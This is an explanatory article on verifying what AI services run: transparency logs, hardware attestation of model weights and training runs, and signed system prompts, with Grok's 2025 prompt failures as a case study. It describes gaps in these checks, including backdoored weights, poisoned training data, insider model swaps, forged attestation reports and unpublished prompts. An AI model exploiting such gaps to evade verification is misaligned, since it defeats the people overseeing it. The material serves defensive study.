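A witness is an independent server that compares a log's tree heads before users rely on them. It stores the last tree head it signed for the log. When the operator publishes a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof and adds its own signature if the proof is valid. Users then reject any tree head without enough witness signatures.

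Suppose users require signatures from 7 of 10 witnesses. Any two groups of 7 share at least 4 members, so an operator who wanted users to accept both versions would need at least 4 witnesses to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. With *k* signatures required from *n* witnesses, the overlap is at least 2*k* − *n*. A witness only has to store one tree head per log and check a proof of about a kilobyte. But witnesses don't judge the entries, so the log still needs monitors.

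### What Certificate Transparency has caught

Public logs of this kind first came into wide use for websites. Browsers rely on certificate authorities to vouch for each site's key. In 2011, intruders at the certificate authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and someone used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. The signatures were valid, and there was no public list where Google could have spotted the false certificate. Meiklejohn and colleagues write that Certificate Transparency was created because of this attack.

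Under Certificate Transparency, an authority sends each new certificate to a log. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate, and the site passes the timestamp to visitors' browsers. A browser can accept the timestamp immediately, and anyone who has seen it can ask for an inclusion proof later. If the log can't supply the proof, the timestamp is evidence that the log's operator broke the promise. The main browsers now reject public certificates without timestamps, so authorities have little choice but to log their certificates.

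In the best-known case, in September 2015, Google found advance notice in the logs of a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. Thawte, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued it during testing. Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates. Google then found several more after searching the logs for a few minutes, and Symantec looked again and found another 164, covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Browser makers later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. The logs allowed an outsider to show that Symantec's first account was incomplete, though they did not prevent any of the certificates from being issued.

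### Rekor and signed models

Sigstore brought the same approach to software after attackers inserted malicious code into SolarWinds software updates in 2020. Its log, Rekor, stores each signed model's hash, signature and certificate, but not the model. Rekor gives the publisher an inclusion proof that users can check offline.

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that this assures users that they have the same version as everyone else. That assurance depends on somebody looking for different models released under the same version number. A publisher could log two models and send them to different users, each with a valid inclusion proof. Both entries would be public, but Rekor holds only hashes, so an outsider might see two signatures without realising that both models were released as version 2.1.

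Rekor also lacks the enforcement that makes Certificate Transparency work. Browsers reject unlogged certificates, but most programs that load models will accept an unsigned model. A publisher who wants to keep a release out of the log can sign it with a plain key or an ordinary certificate, which the OMS format also allows. Among the other signing systems that Meiklejohn and colleagues compare, Sigsum and SCITT use a log and the Notary Project does not. In 2025, SCITT's developers still considered it unsuitable for production.

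### Apple's log of Private Cloud Compute releases

Apple has the best-documented log for an AI service. Its Private Cloud Compute servers handle Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. In *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), Apple promised to record a measurement (a hash) of all the code running on these servers in an append-only public log. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers that attest to running a logged release can read it.

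Apple's devices enforce logging much as browsers do. If the system works as Apple describes and there is no split view, the company can't secretly run special software for one user. The user's device would refuse to send data to an unlogged version, and everyone could see the entry for a logged one. Researchers can check the log's consistency, and users can look at records on their own devices to see which software the cloud was running, as *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) notes. People who suspected a split view could therefore compare what they had seen.

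The log covers programs, including the operating system, applications and other executables. Apple publishes the programs themselves within 90 days of the log entry, or when the relevant software updates come out, if that is sooner. Apple protects model files on the servers against alteration in the same way as code, but its list of what the log records does not include weights or system prompts, the most likely places for a backdoor and its trigger.

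Devices automatically check that a server's software is in the log, but only people can judge whether it is any good. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac list the releases, verify the log's consistency, download the programs and run them in a simulated server. The simulated server uses demonstration models, so researchers can learn little from it about the weights that answer real users. Apple pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code on a server, which would defeat the log. It has also commissioned an independent audit of how it sets up the servers.

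*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) cites a criticism by Dittmar and colleagues that PCC lacks reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same program. Apple releases some of PCC's source code, but outsiders can't confirm that the logged programs came from it, so they have to study the compiled programs, which are much harder to read. The 90-day allowance is another weakness, because a harmful release could be in service for weeks before researchers could inspect it. Apple could not then substitute a harmless release, however, because the original's hash would already be in the log.

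In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service to guard against supply-chain tampering, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. It promised to publish all the programs, as it does for its own servers. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Google and Apple developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect it. But Apple phased in the protections over a summer preview, so early users did not have all of them.

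### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute, a similar service that runs its Gemini models for mobile users, also has a transparency log. NCC Group (2025), a security company that audited the service, reviewed the log's protocol and cryptography, including how the system matches programs against the log. Google's *Private AI Compute technical brief* links to instructions for a published ledger. For the first release, however, Google relied on an outside auditor's approval of the design and said that mechanisms for deeper independent verification would come later. An audit of a log's design is useful, but it gives the public no information about releases made after the audit.

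| Log | What it records | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Website certificates | Browsers check for timestamps; domain owners and researchers run monitors |
| Rekor | Hashes, signatures and signers' certificates, for weights and any other files the publisher signs | Users who choose to verify; publishers who watch for their own names |
| Apple's PCC log | Hashes of server software | Apple devices, automatically; researchers, if they choose to |
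| Google's Private AI Compute log | Server software | NCC Group reviewed the design and cryptography |

### False, unread and confidential entries

An entry in a log may be false or harmful. Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that Certificate Transparency never guaranteed that logged certificates were good, and a developer can likewise log a model that contains a backdoor. The log still helps, because an attacker who can't give one customer a special model has to give everyone the same bad one, and more people then have a chance to notice, but someone has to examine the model. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* points out that weights can produce complex, input-dependent behaviour without the visible branches a reviewer would look for in ordinary code. It argues that reviewers need the whole package, including weights, settings and the tools a model can call, and not only the programs.

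A log also doesn't deter anyone if nobody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address where the internet company Cloudflare runs a widely used lookup service. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders drew attention to them. Cloudflare offers log alerts to its customers, but it admitted that it had failed to monitor its own address properly. If a company with that expertise can miss a bad entry for over a year, an ordinary model publisher probably can too.

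If only the developer knows which releases are legitimate, its own staff have to monitor the log. They may catch a change made by an intruder or a junior engineer, but an executive could tell them to ignore an entry.

Developers may want to keep log entries confidential because a list of releases could show competitors how often a company updates its models, or reveal a product before its launch. The usual solution is to log only hashes, as Rekor does. For a text as short as a system prompt, the developer should log a commitment instead of a plain hash. Even then, a Rekor entry shows which account signed and when.

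Inclusion proofs can also leak information, because they contain the hashes of neighbouring entries. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a remedy for lists of training data, based on the logs that messaging services use for their users' encryption keys. Every entry is a commitment, and a secret key determines its position in the tree. The developer can prove that a position is correct without revealing the key, so a checker learns whether one item is on the list and nothing about the others.

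A monitor that sees only a hash can tell that something changed but not what changed. Apple deals with this by publishing the software later, but a company that sells access to a closed model is unlikely to publish its weights on any schedule. The public could learn from a log of those weights at most that a new version had appeared on a certain day, and only an auditor with access to the weights could find out more.

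## Hardware that vouches for the software it runs

A public log can show which versions of a program a developer has released, but a server could still be running something else. An outsider has to rely on what the server reports about itself, and an intruder who controls its operating system can make it report anything. Hardware attestation addresses this problem by having the processor sign the report with a key that the operating system cannot read.

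### From a key in the chip to a key for the weights

Suppose a developer wants to run a secret model on a cloud company's servers. The developer encrypts the weights and wants to give the decryption key only to servers running software it has approved.

The chip maker gives each processor a private signing key, which stays inside the hardware, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next before running it, beginning with code that nobody can alter. The hardware combines the hashes in a register, *r*, which software can add to but cannot set to a value of its choice:

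r₁ = H(r₀ ‖ H(firmware))

r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ H(operating system))

r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ H(model-serving program))

If an intruder has altered the operating system, r₂ and r₃ will both be different. The altered system can't hide this, because the firmware added the system's hash to the register before the system ran.

The developer's key server now sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs the nonce together with the final measurement:

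σ = Sign(chip's private key, r₃ ‖ nonce)

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) gives a condensed version of this formula, with a single hash of the code in place of r₃. The nonce stops an intruder from reusing a report that the server produced before the break-in. The key server checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, and compares r₃ with its list of reference values, which are the measurements of approved software.

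If everything matches, the key server releases the key that decrypts the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to do this safely. The approved program generates a new key pair and includes the public key in the signed report, and the key server encrypts the decryption key with that public key. An intruder who forwards a genuine report from another server gets back a message only that server can read.

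A server with altered software can still start, but it can't decrypt the model. This is more reliable than an alarm, which someone has to notice and act on.

### Protecting the software after it loads

The measurement describes the software as it was when it loaded. It would be of little use if an administrator could edit the program in memory a minute later, so attestation is usually combined with a trusted execution environment. In this environment, the processor encrypts the protected software's memory, disables debugging tools, and blocks access by the rest of the machine, including the hypervisor, the program that a cloud company uses to divide one server among several customers.

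Early versions, such as Intel's SGX, had little memory and needed specially written programs, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains. Newer processors can protect an entire virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. These confidential virtual machines can run ordinary software and, according to *OTRO* (2026), use terabytes of memory. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

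The weights need a separate check. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the measured program is a general-purpose loader that can run many different models, so its measurement does not identify the weights. An insider with authority to install models could give an approved loader the wrong model without changing the measurement. To rule this out, the loader must also hash the weights and include the hash in the signed report. Intel's reports have a field for such additions, which could also hold the hash of a system prompt.

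### Including the GPU

Large models run mostly on GPUs or other accelerators, which are separate from the processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include them. The first is to have the processor reserve an ordinary accelerator for the protected software, but they warn that this is "not airtight" because the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. The second, better option is to use an accelerator with its own protections.

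NVIDIA has built these protections into its data-centre GPUs since the H100. The GPU measures its own firmware and settings and signs a separate report. It also agrees encryption keys with the confidential virtual machine, so the cloud company can't read or alter the data passing between them. The newer Blackwell generation also encrypts traffic between GPUs on the same server.

The key server must require both the processor's report and the GPU's. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a dishonest host that connects an unprotected GPU. The processor's measurements of its own software could still look right, and the checker would notice the problem only because the GPU's report was missing.

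In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much this protection slows computation. They ran the same work on one server with eight B200 GPUs, first with the protection on and then with it off. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an obvious interest in a low figure, but they report bad results as well as good ones. With the protection on, serving MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, was about 3% slower on eight GPUs and 1.5% slower on four when the answers were 2,048 tokens long. When the answers were 256 tokens long, the slowdown on eight GPUs rose to about 14%. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process a prompt, and this stage is a larger share of the work when the answer is short.

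The calculations ran at full speed. The delays came from encrypting data and commands sent to and between the GPUs. Sending one command to a GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. A test program that sent about 180 commands for each step of an answer ran 2.4 times slower under protection, but only 4% slower when it sent them as one bundle. Popular serving software was not yet fully adapted to this, and lost 35% to 39% of its speed on a single GPU until Asad and Grunseid modified it.

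Producing and checking the reports takes little time. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H200 GPU that averaged about 1.2 seconds for the whole exchange over 100 attempts. A server has to do this when it starts and perhaps at intervals afterwards, so the delay hardly matters.

Other accelerators are less far along. Jang reports in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, did not support confidential computing as of October 2025.

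### Apple and Google

In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the user's phone or laptop checks the server's report against the public log. Apple also ruled out special access for its own engineers, even during a serious outage, and any way to widen their access by loading extra software onto a running server. The measurement is more informative as a result, because staff have no approved way to change the software after the server has reported on it.

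Apple first built the service on its own chips. When it extended the service to Google's data centres in 2026, it had to rely on Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple therefore requires hardware from at least two independent vendors to attest to any component that could leak user data if compromised, so an attacker who stole one vendor's signing key would still need another's. Apple also measures and publishes the software that runs outside the confidential virtual machine, instead of relying on the processor to isolate the virtual machine from it. Although Google owns the machines, only Apple decides which software its customers' devices trust.

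Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a longer chain of checks. The user's device checks a front-end server, which runs in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. The front-end server and the servers behind it check one another, down to the TPUs that run the Gemini model. Google says the TPUs are in a hardened platform with privacy and security properties "comparable to a typical TEE". Nobody can log in to these machines and run commands, and a server gets its credentials only if its measurements match Google's internal reference values.

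The user's device never checks the TPUs directly. It relies on the front-end server to have checked them, or to have checked another server that did. As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so. Until they can, the public has to trust Google's claim that the programs in its published ledger are the ones the servers attested to, whereas Apple's design lets outsiders check more.

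Neither company says in its account that the user's device checks a hash of the weights. Both systems are designed mainly to keep user data private, and running a different model in the same approved software would not necessarily compromise that privacy. The systems therefore offer users less protection against a swapped model than against eavesdropping.

### Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design

In June 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, published a design that protects the model weights as well as the user's data. Their paper reports no deployment or measurements. Anthropic described the design as "just a sketch of our research", according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

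Its discussion of where to keep the key that decrypts the weights is the most useful part for someone worried about insiders. A cloud company's key service is the easiest choice because it may already be able to check attestation reports. However, an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could rewrite the rules and give themselves the key. The developer could run its own key server instead, but would have to build it securely and connect it to the cloud over an outside network.

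The strictest option is to generate the key inside the trusted execution environment and never let it out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's guidance as effectively requiring this for models that need its two highest security levels. This option is also the hardest to build, partly because some of these environments have no permanent storage and lose the key when they shut down.

They also recommend logging every use of the key. For the riskiest models, they suggest keeping the key server offline except when a server needs to load the weights. An insider would then have fewer chances to request the key unnoticed.

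### The Weight Custody Manifest

A developer has less control over its model when a customer insists on running it on the customer's own machines. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a proposed standard for this situation called the Weight Custody Manifest. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the serving software allowed to decrypt them. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key server, both sign it.

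The exchange follows the steps above. The server answers a fresh challenge with a report from its processor and, if the manifest requires it, one from its GPU, and then receives a key that only the attested server can unlock. It must renew its authorisation regularly, and if it fails to, it must stop serving the model and erase the key. The manifest can also refer to an OpenSSF model signature, which would tie permission to decrypt the model to the publisher's signature on it.

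The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, describes a public demonstration. The key server released a key to software with an approved measurement, then refused one to software with a different measurement. But the reports were synthetic, the key was a placeholder, and no model was involved. The demonstration shows that the program compares measurements correctly, which is the easy part. The standard's 91 public tests also use made-up processor certificates, and they don't test the cryptographic checks on GPU reports.

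Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, including an NVIDIA H100 and servers with AMD and Intel processors. That is better evidence, but it comes from the company promoting the standard. Siddique says the tests are no substitute for independent certification.

### What an attested training job records

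A checker can't tell an ordinary training update from an intruder's edit using a hash alone. With attestation, the checker can verify the training program and its inputs, and accept whatever weights that program produces.

Chantasantitam and colleagues describe what the record should contain. The training program hashes the model's design, the dataset, the training settings, the tokenizer and the finished weights. It puts these hashes in the processor's signed report, alongside the measurement of the program itself. The record also includes the GPU's report. If an engineer changed the training code, the program's measurement would change, and swapping the dataset would change the dataset's hash. The record can also link to other records, so a customer could trace an answer to a fine-tuned model and then to the data used for fine-tuning.

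Large datasets complicate this, because they don't fit in protected memory. If the program hashed the dataset and then left it on an ordinary disk, an intruder could alter a document before the program read it. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead hash each record at the moment the program reads it. As in *Sentry*, the order in which the program reads the records must not affect the result, so the method multiplies the hashes together:

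M = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q

Here dᵢ is the *i*th record and q is a prime number 2,048 bits long. The program hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, so M will change if an intruder swaps records 5 and 9 on the disk.

The test used a server with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. Training GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, took about 6.7 hours. Recording added three seconds when the dataset fitted in protected memory and 24 minutes when the program read it from disk. Recording took a smaller share of the time for larger models, because hashing a record took about 2.4 milliseconds for every model, while the training computation took 43 milliseconds per record for GPT-2 and 200 to 380 for the models with 4 to 8 billion weights. If this pattern holds, recording should add very little to the time needed to train a much larger model on similar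 records.

Recording accounted for 38% of the total time spent preparing the data, because cleaning and reformatting text takes so little computation. But a developer has to prepare a dataset only once and can then use it for many training runs.

### Atlas and other approaches

A year earlier, *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), by Intel researchers, proposed a broader system designed to cover a model's whole history, from data preparation through training and testing to release. A small program runs beside each job, hashes all its inputs and outputs, and signs the record with a key generated inside the trusted execution environment. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a checker can follow the chain backwards. A modified version of Sigstore's Rekor log stores the records.

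Atlas also checks inputs before a job uses them. If a hub delivers a dataset whose hash doesn't match the known good value, Atlas detects the mismatch before training starts. Spoczynski and colleagues tried the system on two small fine-tuning jobs, one with the language model BERT and one with a model that ranks search results. They report that it added less than 8% to training time, mostly for writing the records, and describe these tests as preliminary.

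Chantasantitam and colleagues point out two gaps in Atlas. It does not protect the GPU, where most of a large model's training happens. It also hashes whole files, so it could miss a change made after the hashing but before the program reads a record. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge the GPU problem and expect newer hardware to help.

EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are working on commercial versions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes EQTY's approach, in which keys in the processor and GPU sign both a record of the software first loaded and a temporary key, which then signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor can use the signatures only with detailed logs of that code and data, because hashes do not show what the files contain.

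For older GPUs without built-in protection, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes keeping the model and the most sensitive steps in the processor's trusted execution environment. The GPU does the heavy calculations, and the processor repeats a random sample of them to catch errors.

The published costs are hard to compare because they start from different baselines.

| Task | Hardware | Added cost | Baseline |
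|---|---|---|---|
| Serving a model with 229 billion weights (Asad and Grunseid) | Eight B200 GPUs | About 3% for long answers, 14% for short ones | Same server, unprotected |
| Training a model with 41 billion weights (Asad and Grunseid) | Eight B200 GPUs | 13%, or 24% with 8-bit arithmetic | Same server, unprotected |
| Recording the training of GPT-2 (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | One H100 GPU | 0.014% to 5.6% | Protected server, no recording |
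| Recording the fine-tuning of models with 4 to 8 billion weights (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | One H100 GPU | 0.1% to 2.3% | Protected server, no recording |
| Fine-tuning small models with Atlas (Spoczynski and colleagues) | Intel processors | Under 8% | Not specified |

A developer would bear the overhead of both protection and recording. Based on the figures above, protection appears to add more overhead for a big model. Asad and Grunseid's headline range of 10% to 13% for training excludes their result for 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format meant to speed up training.

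### The distance to a frontier training run

Each of these measurements involved only one server. Developers train their most capable models on tens of thousands of GPUs or more, which constantly exchange results over a network. No one has shown that attestation works well on such clusters.

The network is the most obvious obstacle. In large clusters, GPUs normally send data straight to a network card. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so the data must go through the processor, over an encrypted connection that carries about 10 GB per second for each GPU. A modern training cluster commonly provides about 50 GB per second per GPU, so exchanges between servers might take around five times as long. This estimate is rough because Asad and Grunseid did not test more than one server. They expect a new hardware standard, TDISP, to allow direct connections again by bringing the network card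 inside the protected area, but their equipment did not yet support it.

Records from many servers also have to be combined. The multiplied hashes help, because each server can compute a value for its share of the data, and anyone can multiply those values to get the value for the whole dataset. But a single compromised server could pass bad results to all the others, whose own records would look normal. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave this problem to future work, as do Spoczynski and colleagues.

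Attested serving is much easier to expand than attested training. Each answer needs only a few machines, so a company can add attested servers one at a time. This probably helps explain why Apple and Google already offer attested services to the public, while attested training is still at the prototype stage.

### Trusting the chip and its maker

Every check in this chain depends on the chip maker. Duddu and He explicitly assume that all parties trust the manufacturer and accept any report signed with its attestation key. Someone who obtained such a key could forge a report for a machine running any software. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has extracted the key from the hardware.

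In laboratory experiments in 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers defeated protections in current Intel and AMD processors, in some cases well enough to forge attestation reports. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop such attacks, and noze quotes an NVIDIA document that makes the same exclusion for "sophisticated physical attacks" on the H100.

The exclusion matters most when the suspected attacker owns the machine. A cloud customer can reasonably expect locked doors and guards to keep strangers away from the servers, but a model developer that ships its weights to a customer's building has no such protection. The Weight Custody Manifest addresses this second situation.

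### Reference values that outsiders can't check

A measurement is a number, so an outsider learns nothing from a match without knowing which software produces that number and what the software does.

Publishing the source code is not enough unless the build is reproducible. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that every stage must be reproducible, including the packaging that turns the program into an image the hardware can measure. If that isn't possible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with the source code, though this takes more work and skill.

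Google checks its servers against internal reference values, so it can tell whether they are running software it approved, which helps protect against intruders. An outsider who can't see the values or rebuild the software learns much less from the check. Within a company, the person who maintains the list of reference values has power similar to that of a signing key holder, because they can admit a different program by adding one number to the list.

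### Approved software with flaws

Software can match its reference value and still be unsafe. Siddique gives an example: "An attested application with an approved export function still has that function." If the approved program can send the weights to an outside address, the server running it will still pass attestation.

A bug can have the same effect. The loader has to process files and network messages from outside the protected area, and a mistake in its code could let an intruder take control of the program while it runs. The measurement would not change, because the hardware took it when the program loaded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend making the protected program small and removing every component it doesn't need. Apple restarts some of its shared software frequently, which limits how long an intruder could stay in control.

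Old versions are a risk here, as they are with signed prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could run a retired program and use a known flaw in it to reach the weights, unless the key server has stopped accepting that program's measurement.

Attested training has the same weakness. If the approved dataset already contains poisoned examples that give the model a backdoor, the chip will still sign an accurate record of the training run.

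## Showing which system prompt was in force

Hardware can sign the hash of a system prompt as easily as the hash of a program. Most AI services don't offer users a signed hash of the prompt, so someone who gets a strange answer can't check which instructions the model was given. This became a practical problem in 2025, when xAI had to explain a series of embarrassing failures by its chatbot, Grok.

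### Grok's instructions in 2025

In February, Grok briefly ignored sources that said Musk and President Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee for pushing an unapproved prompt change. According to eWeek, Babuschkin said that the employee had not asked for confirmation and that code reviewers had missed the change. Users found the instruction because xAI did not try to hide Grok's prompt, and xAI removed the instruction after they complained.

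In May 2025, Grok spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said somebody had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person was able to change the prompt, or why nobody at the company noticed at first.

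The July failure was worse, and its cause is harder to establish. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI itself changed Grok's published instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes a new instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports another to treat some information from the media as biased. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

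xAI blamed neither line. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its explanation that an update to "an upstream code path" on the night of 7 July had changed Grok's behaviour. The update was live for 16 hours, and old code in it made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones, according to the apology in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). xAI said this had nothing to do with the underlying language model. But on the day of the apology Musk complained of having spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, with "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative reports. Both accounts could be true, since a model with bad habits from training may need only a small push. Outsiders had no means of working out how much the code, the prompt and the weights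 had each contributed.

Signed prompts would have helped with some of these failures. If xAI's servers had refused any prompt that lacked a reviewer's signature, the May change would probably not have loaded, unless the person who made it could also use the signing key. The February case is less clear, because reviewers who missed the change might have signed it too. In July, xAI itself chose the "politically incorrect" line, so the prompt would have carried a valid signature. A signature on the prompt would not have covered the upstream code.

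### Which of xAI's remedies outsiders can check

xAI keeps its published prompts in a GitHub repository that anyone can read. On the first day, Newsday quoted an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". In July, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, linked to the edit xAI made after users caught Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions. The edit added a line requiring Grok's answers to come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

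The repository also gives some protection against undisclosed changes to old prompts. Git, the software behind it, identifies each version by a hash that also covers the version before it. If xAI altered an old prompt, anyone who had kept a copy of the repository could see that the hashes no longer matched.

However, nothing in the repository connects it to the servers that run Grok, and there is evidence that the published prompts differed from those in use. xAI's explanation of the July failure quoted a prompt instructing Grok to speak bluntly and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this text appeared nowhere in the repository's history. The omission may have been accidental, because staff were updating the repository by hand. Willison called this "clearly not adequate" and recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it went live.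 That would prevent accidental omissions, but the public would still have to trust xAI's publishing system.

Outsiders can judge the other two remedies only by their results. The July failure came less than eight weeks after xAI promised them. It counts against the monitoring team, because a bad update stayed live for 16 hours on a platform where millions of people could see the output. It does not prove that the new prompt review failed, since xAI blamed code instead.

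Outsiders can also test what a prompt does. *The New York Times* questioned Grok as its prompts changed. The Decoder reports that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, while answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left. Prompts therefore strongly affect a model's politics but don't fully determine them, so knowing the exact prompt would not be enough to predict the answers.

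### Publishing, signing and proving use

Few developers publish their system prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, found in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed none for their frontier systems. Anthropic had published prompts for six Claude models and promised to log changes to them, and it listed one to four updates for each. Those updates do not apply to Anthropic's API, where businesses write their own prompts. The published versions also leave out descriptions of the model's tools, which are instructions too. In July, the Future of Life Institute noted that whoever hosts an open-weight model can choose its prompt, and that DeepSeek did not disclose the one in its own service.

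Readers of a published prompt learn which prompt the developer says it uses. A signature adds little for them if the prompt is on the company's own website, because they already know it comes from the company. Signing is more useful inside the company, where a server can check the signature and refuse an altered prompt. It also helps in a dispute, because the developer can't easily deny having issued a text that carries its signature.

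Neither step shows which prompt produced a particular answer. To check this, a user needs a record made when the model answered and signed by something the developer can't reprogram at will.

| Level of assurance | What an outsider learns | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published prompt | The text the developer says it uses | The server may run another text, or the developer may have left parts out |
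| Signed prompt | That a key holder issued exactly this text | The server may have loaded another text |
| Signed record of each answer, backed by hardware attestation | That this prompt, model and input produced this answer | The hardware or the recording program may be flawed, and the prompt may be harmful |

### The Trusted Model Environment

Duddu and He's Trusted Model Environment, published in September 2026, produces records of the strongest kind. It is meant for people who want to run a language model over confidential data without trusting one another or the server's owner. In one example, three parties each hold a private list of prescribed drugs. They want to know which drug classes with a shared bleeding risk they all prescribe, without revealing their lists.

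Everyone depends on the system prompt because it contains the question. If the server's owner could secretly replace it with an instruction to print every drug, the lists would leak even with the approved model running on approved hardware.

The system runs in a trusted execution environment and makes three signed records. At startup it hashes the model's weights, including any adapter:

m = Sign(key, H(weights) ‖ nonce)

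It then commits to each party's input:

i = Sign(key, H(input) ‖ nonce)

After the model has answered, it ties everything together:

a = Sign(key, H(prompt ‖ i ‖ m ‖ output) ‖ nonce)

The key belongs to the protected hardware, and the nonce comes from the checker. Because *a* contains the two earlier records, nobody can change the model, an input, the prompt or the answer without invalidating *a*. The program hashes each input from the copy in protected memory, so the server's owner cannot alter the input between the hashing and the answer.

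Anyone who has the prompt, the input and the answer can recompute the hashes. But the prompt's author may want to keep it secret. For that case, Duddu and He assume that the author publishes a commitment to the prompt, which the checker compares with the hash in the record. The checker learns that the server used the committed prompt without seeing its text. This would suit an AI company that let an auditor read its prompt in private and wanted the public to know that the audited version was in use.

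Outsiders could guess a short or partly known system prompt and check the guess against its hash, unless the prompt's author had mixed in a random number before hashing. Duddu and He's statement that hashes of private values reveal nothing about the values is therefore too strong for such prompts.

The tests ran three models of 7 to 9 billion weights on an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The program hashes the model once, at startup, which took 58 to 65 seconds. This could probably be much faster if the program hashed chunks of the weights in parallel, as Meiklejohn and colleagues' program does, instead of computing a single SHA-256 hash over all of them.

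Producing a record for each answer added only 0.02% to 0.18% to the running time when each record had its own hardware report. The system can instead create a signing key inside the protected environment, have the hardware attest to that key once, and use it to sign later records. This reduced the overhead to 0.014% or less. One hardware report can also cover several people's answers if the program combines their hashes in a Merkle tree.

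The percentages are so small partly because the system is slow. A second model takes 8.6 seconds to check each answer for leaked secrets, and rewriting a flagged answer takes another 29.4 seconds. Hardware attestation took about 10 milliseconds per party when two parties shared a task. That would still be only about 0.5% of the time for an ordinary answer, which takes 1.9 seconds.

A single answer can also depend on several sets of instructions. Qwen3-8B does both the checking and the rewriting, presumably under different instructions. Duddu and He's formulas for these two steps include the model and its output but no prompt, so a verifier who wanted to know what Qwen3-8B had been asked to do would have to rely on the measurement of the surrounding program.

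### Why a prompt is hard to pin down

The Trusted Model Environment uses a fixed system prompt, but commercial services usually assemble theirs for each request. The prompts in xAI's repository are Jinja templates, which are texts with blanks for a program to fill in and conditions for it to evaluate. The program might insert the date, the user's settings or a list of available tools. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection of prompts extracted from commercial models, describes OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5.3 Instant as having parts on personalisation, content references and the use of images.

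Suppose a template contains the line "Today is" followed by a blank for the date. The completed prompt changes at midnight, and so does its hash. If the program also adds the user's name, nearly every user's prompt has a different hash. A checker can't compare these hashes with one approved value, so it has to check the template separately from the text that fills it.

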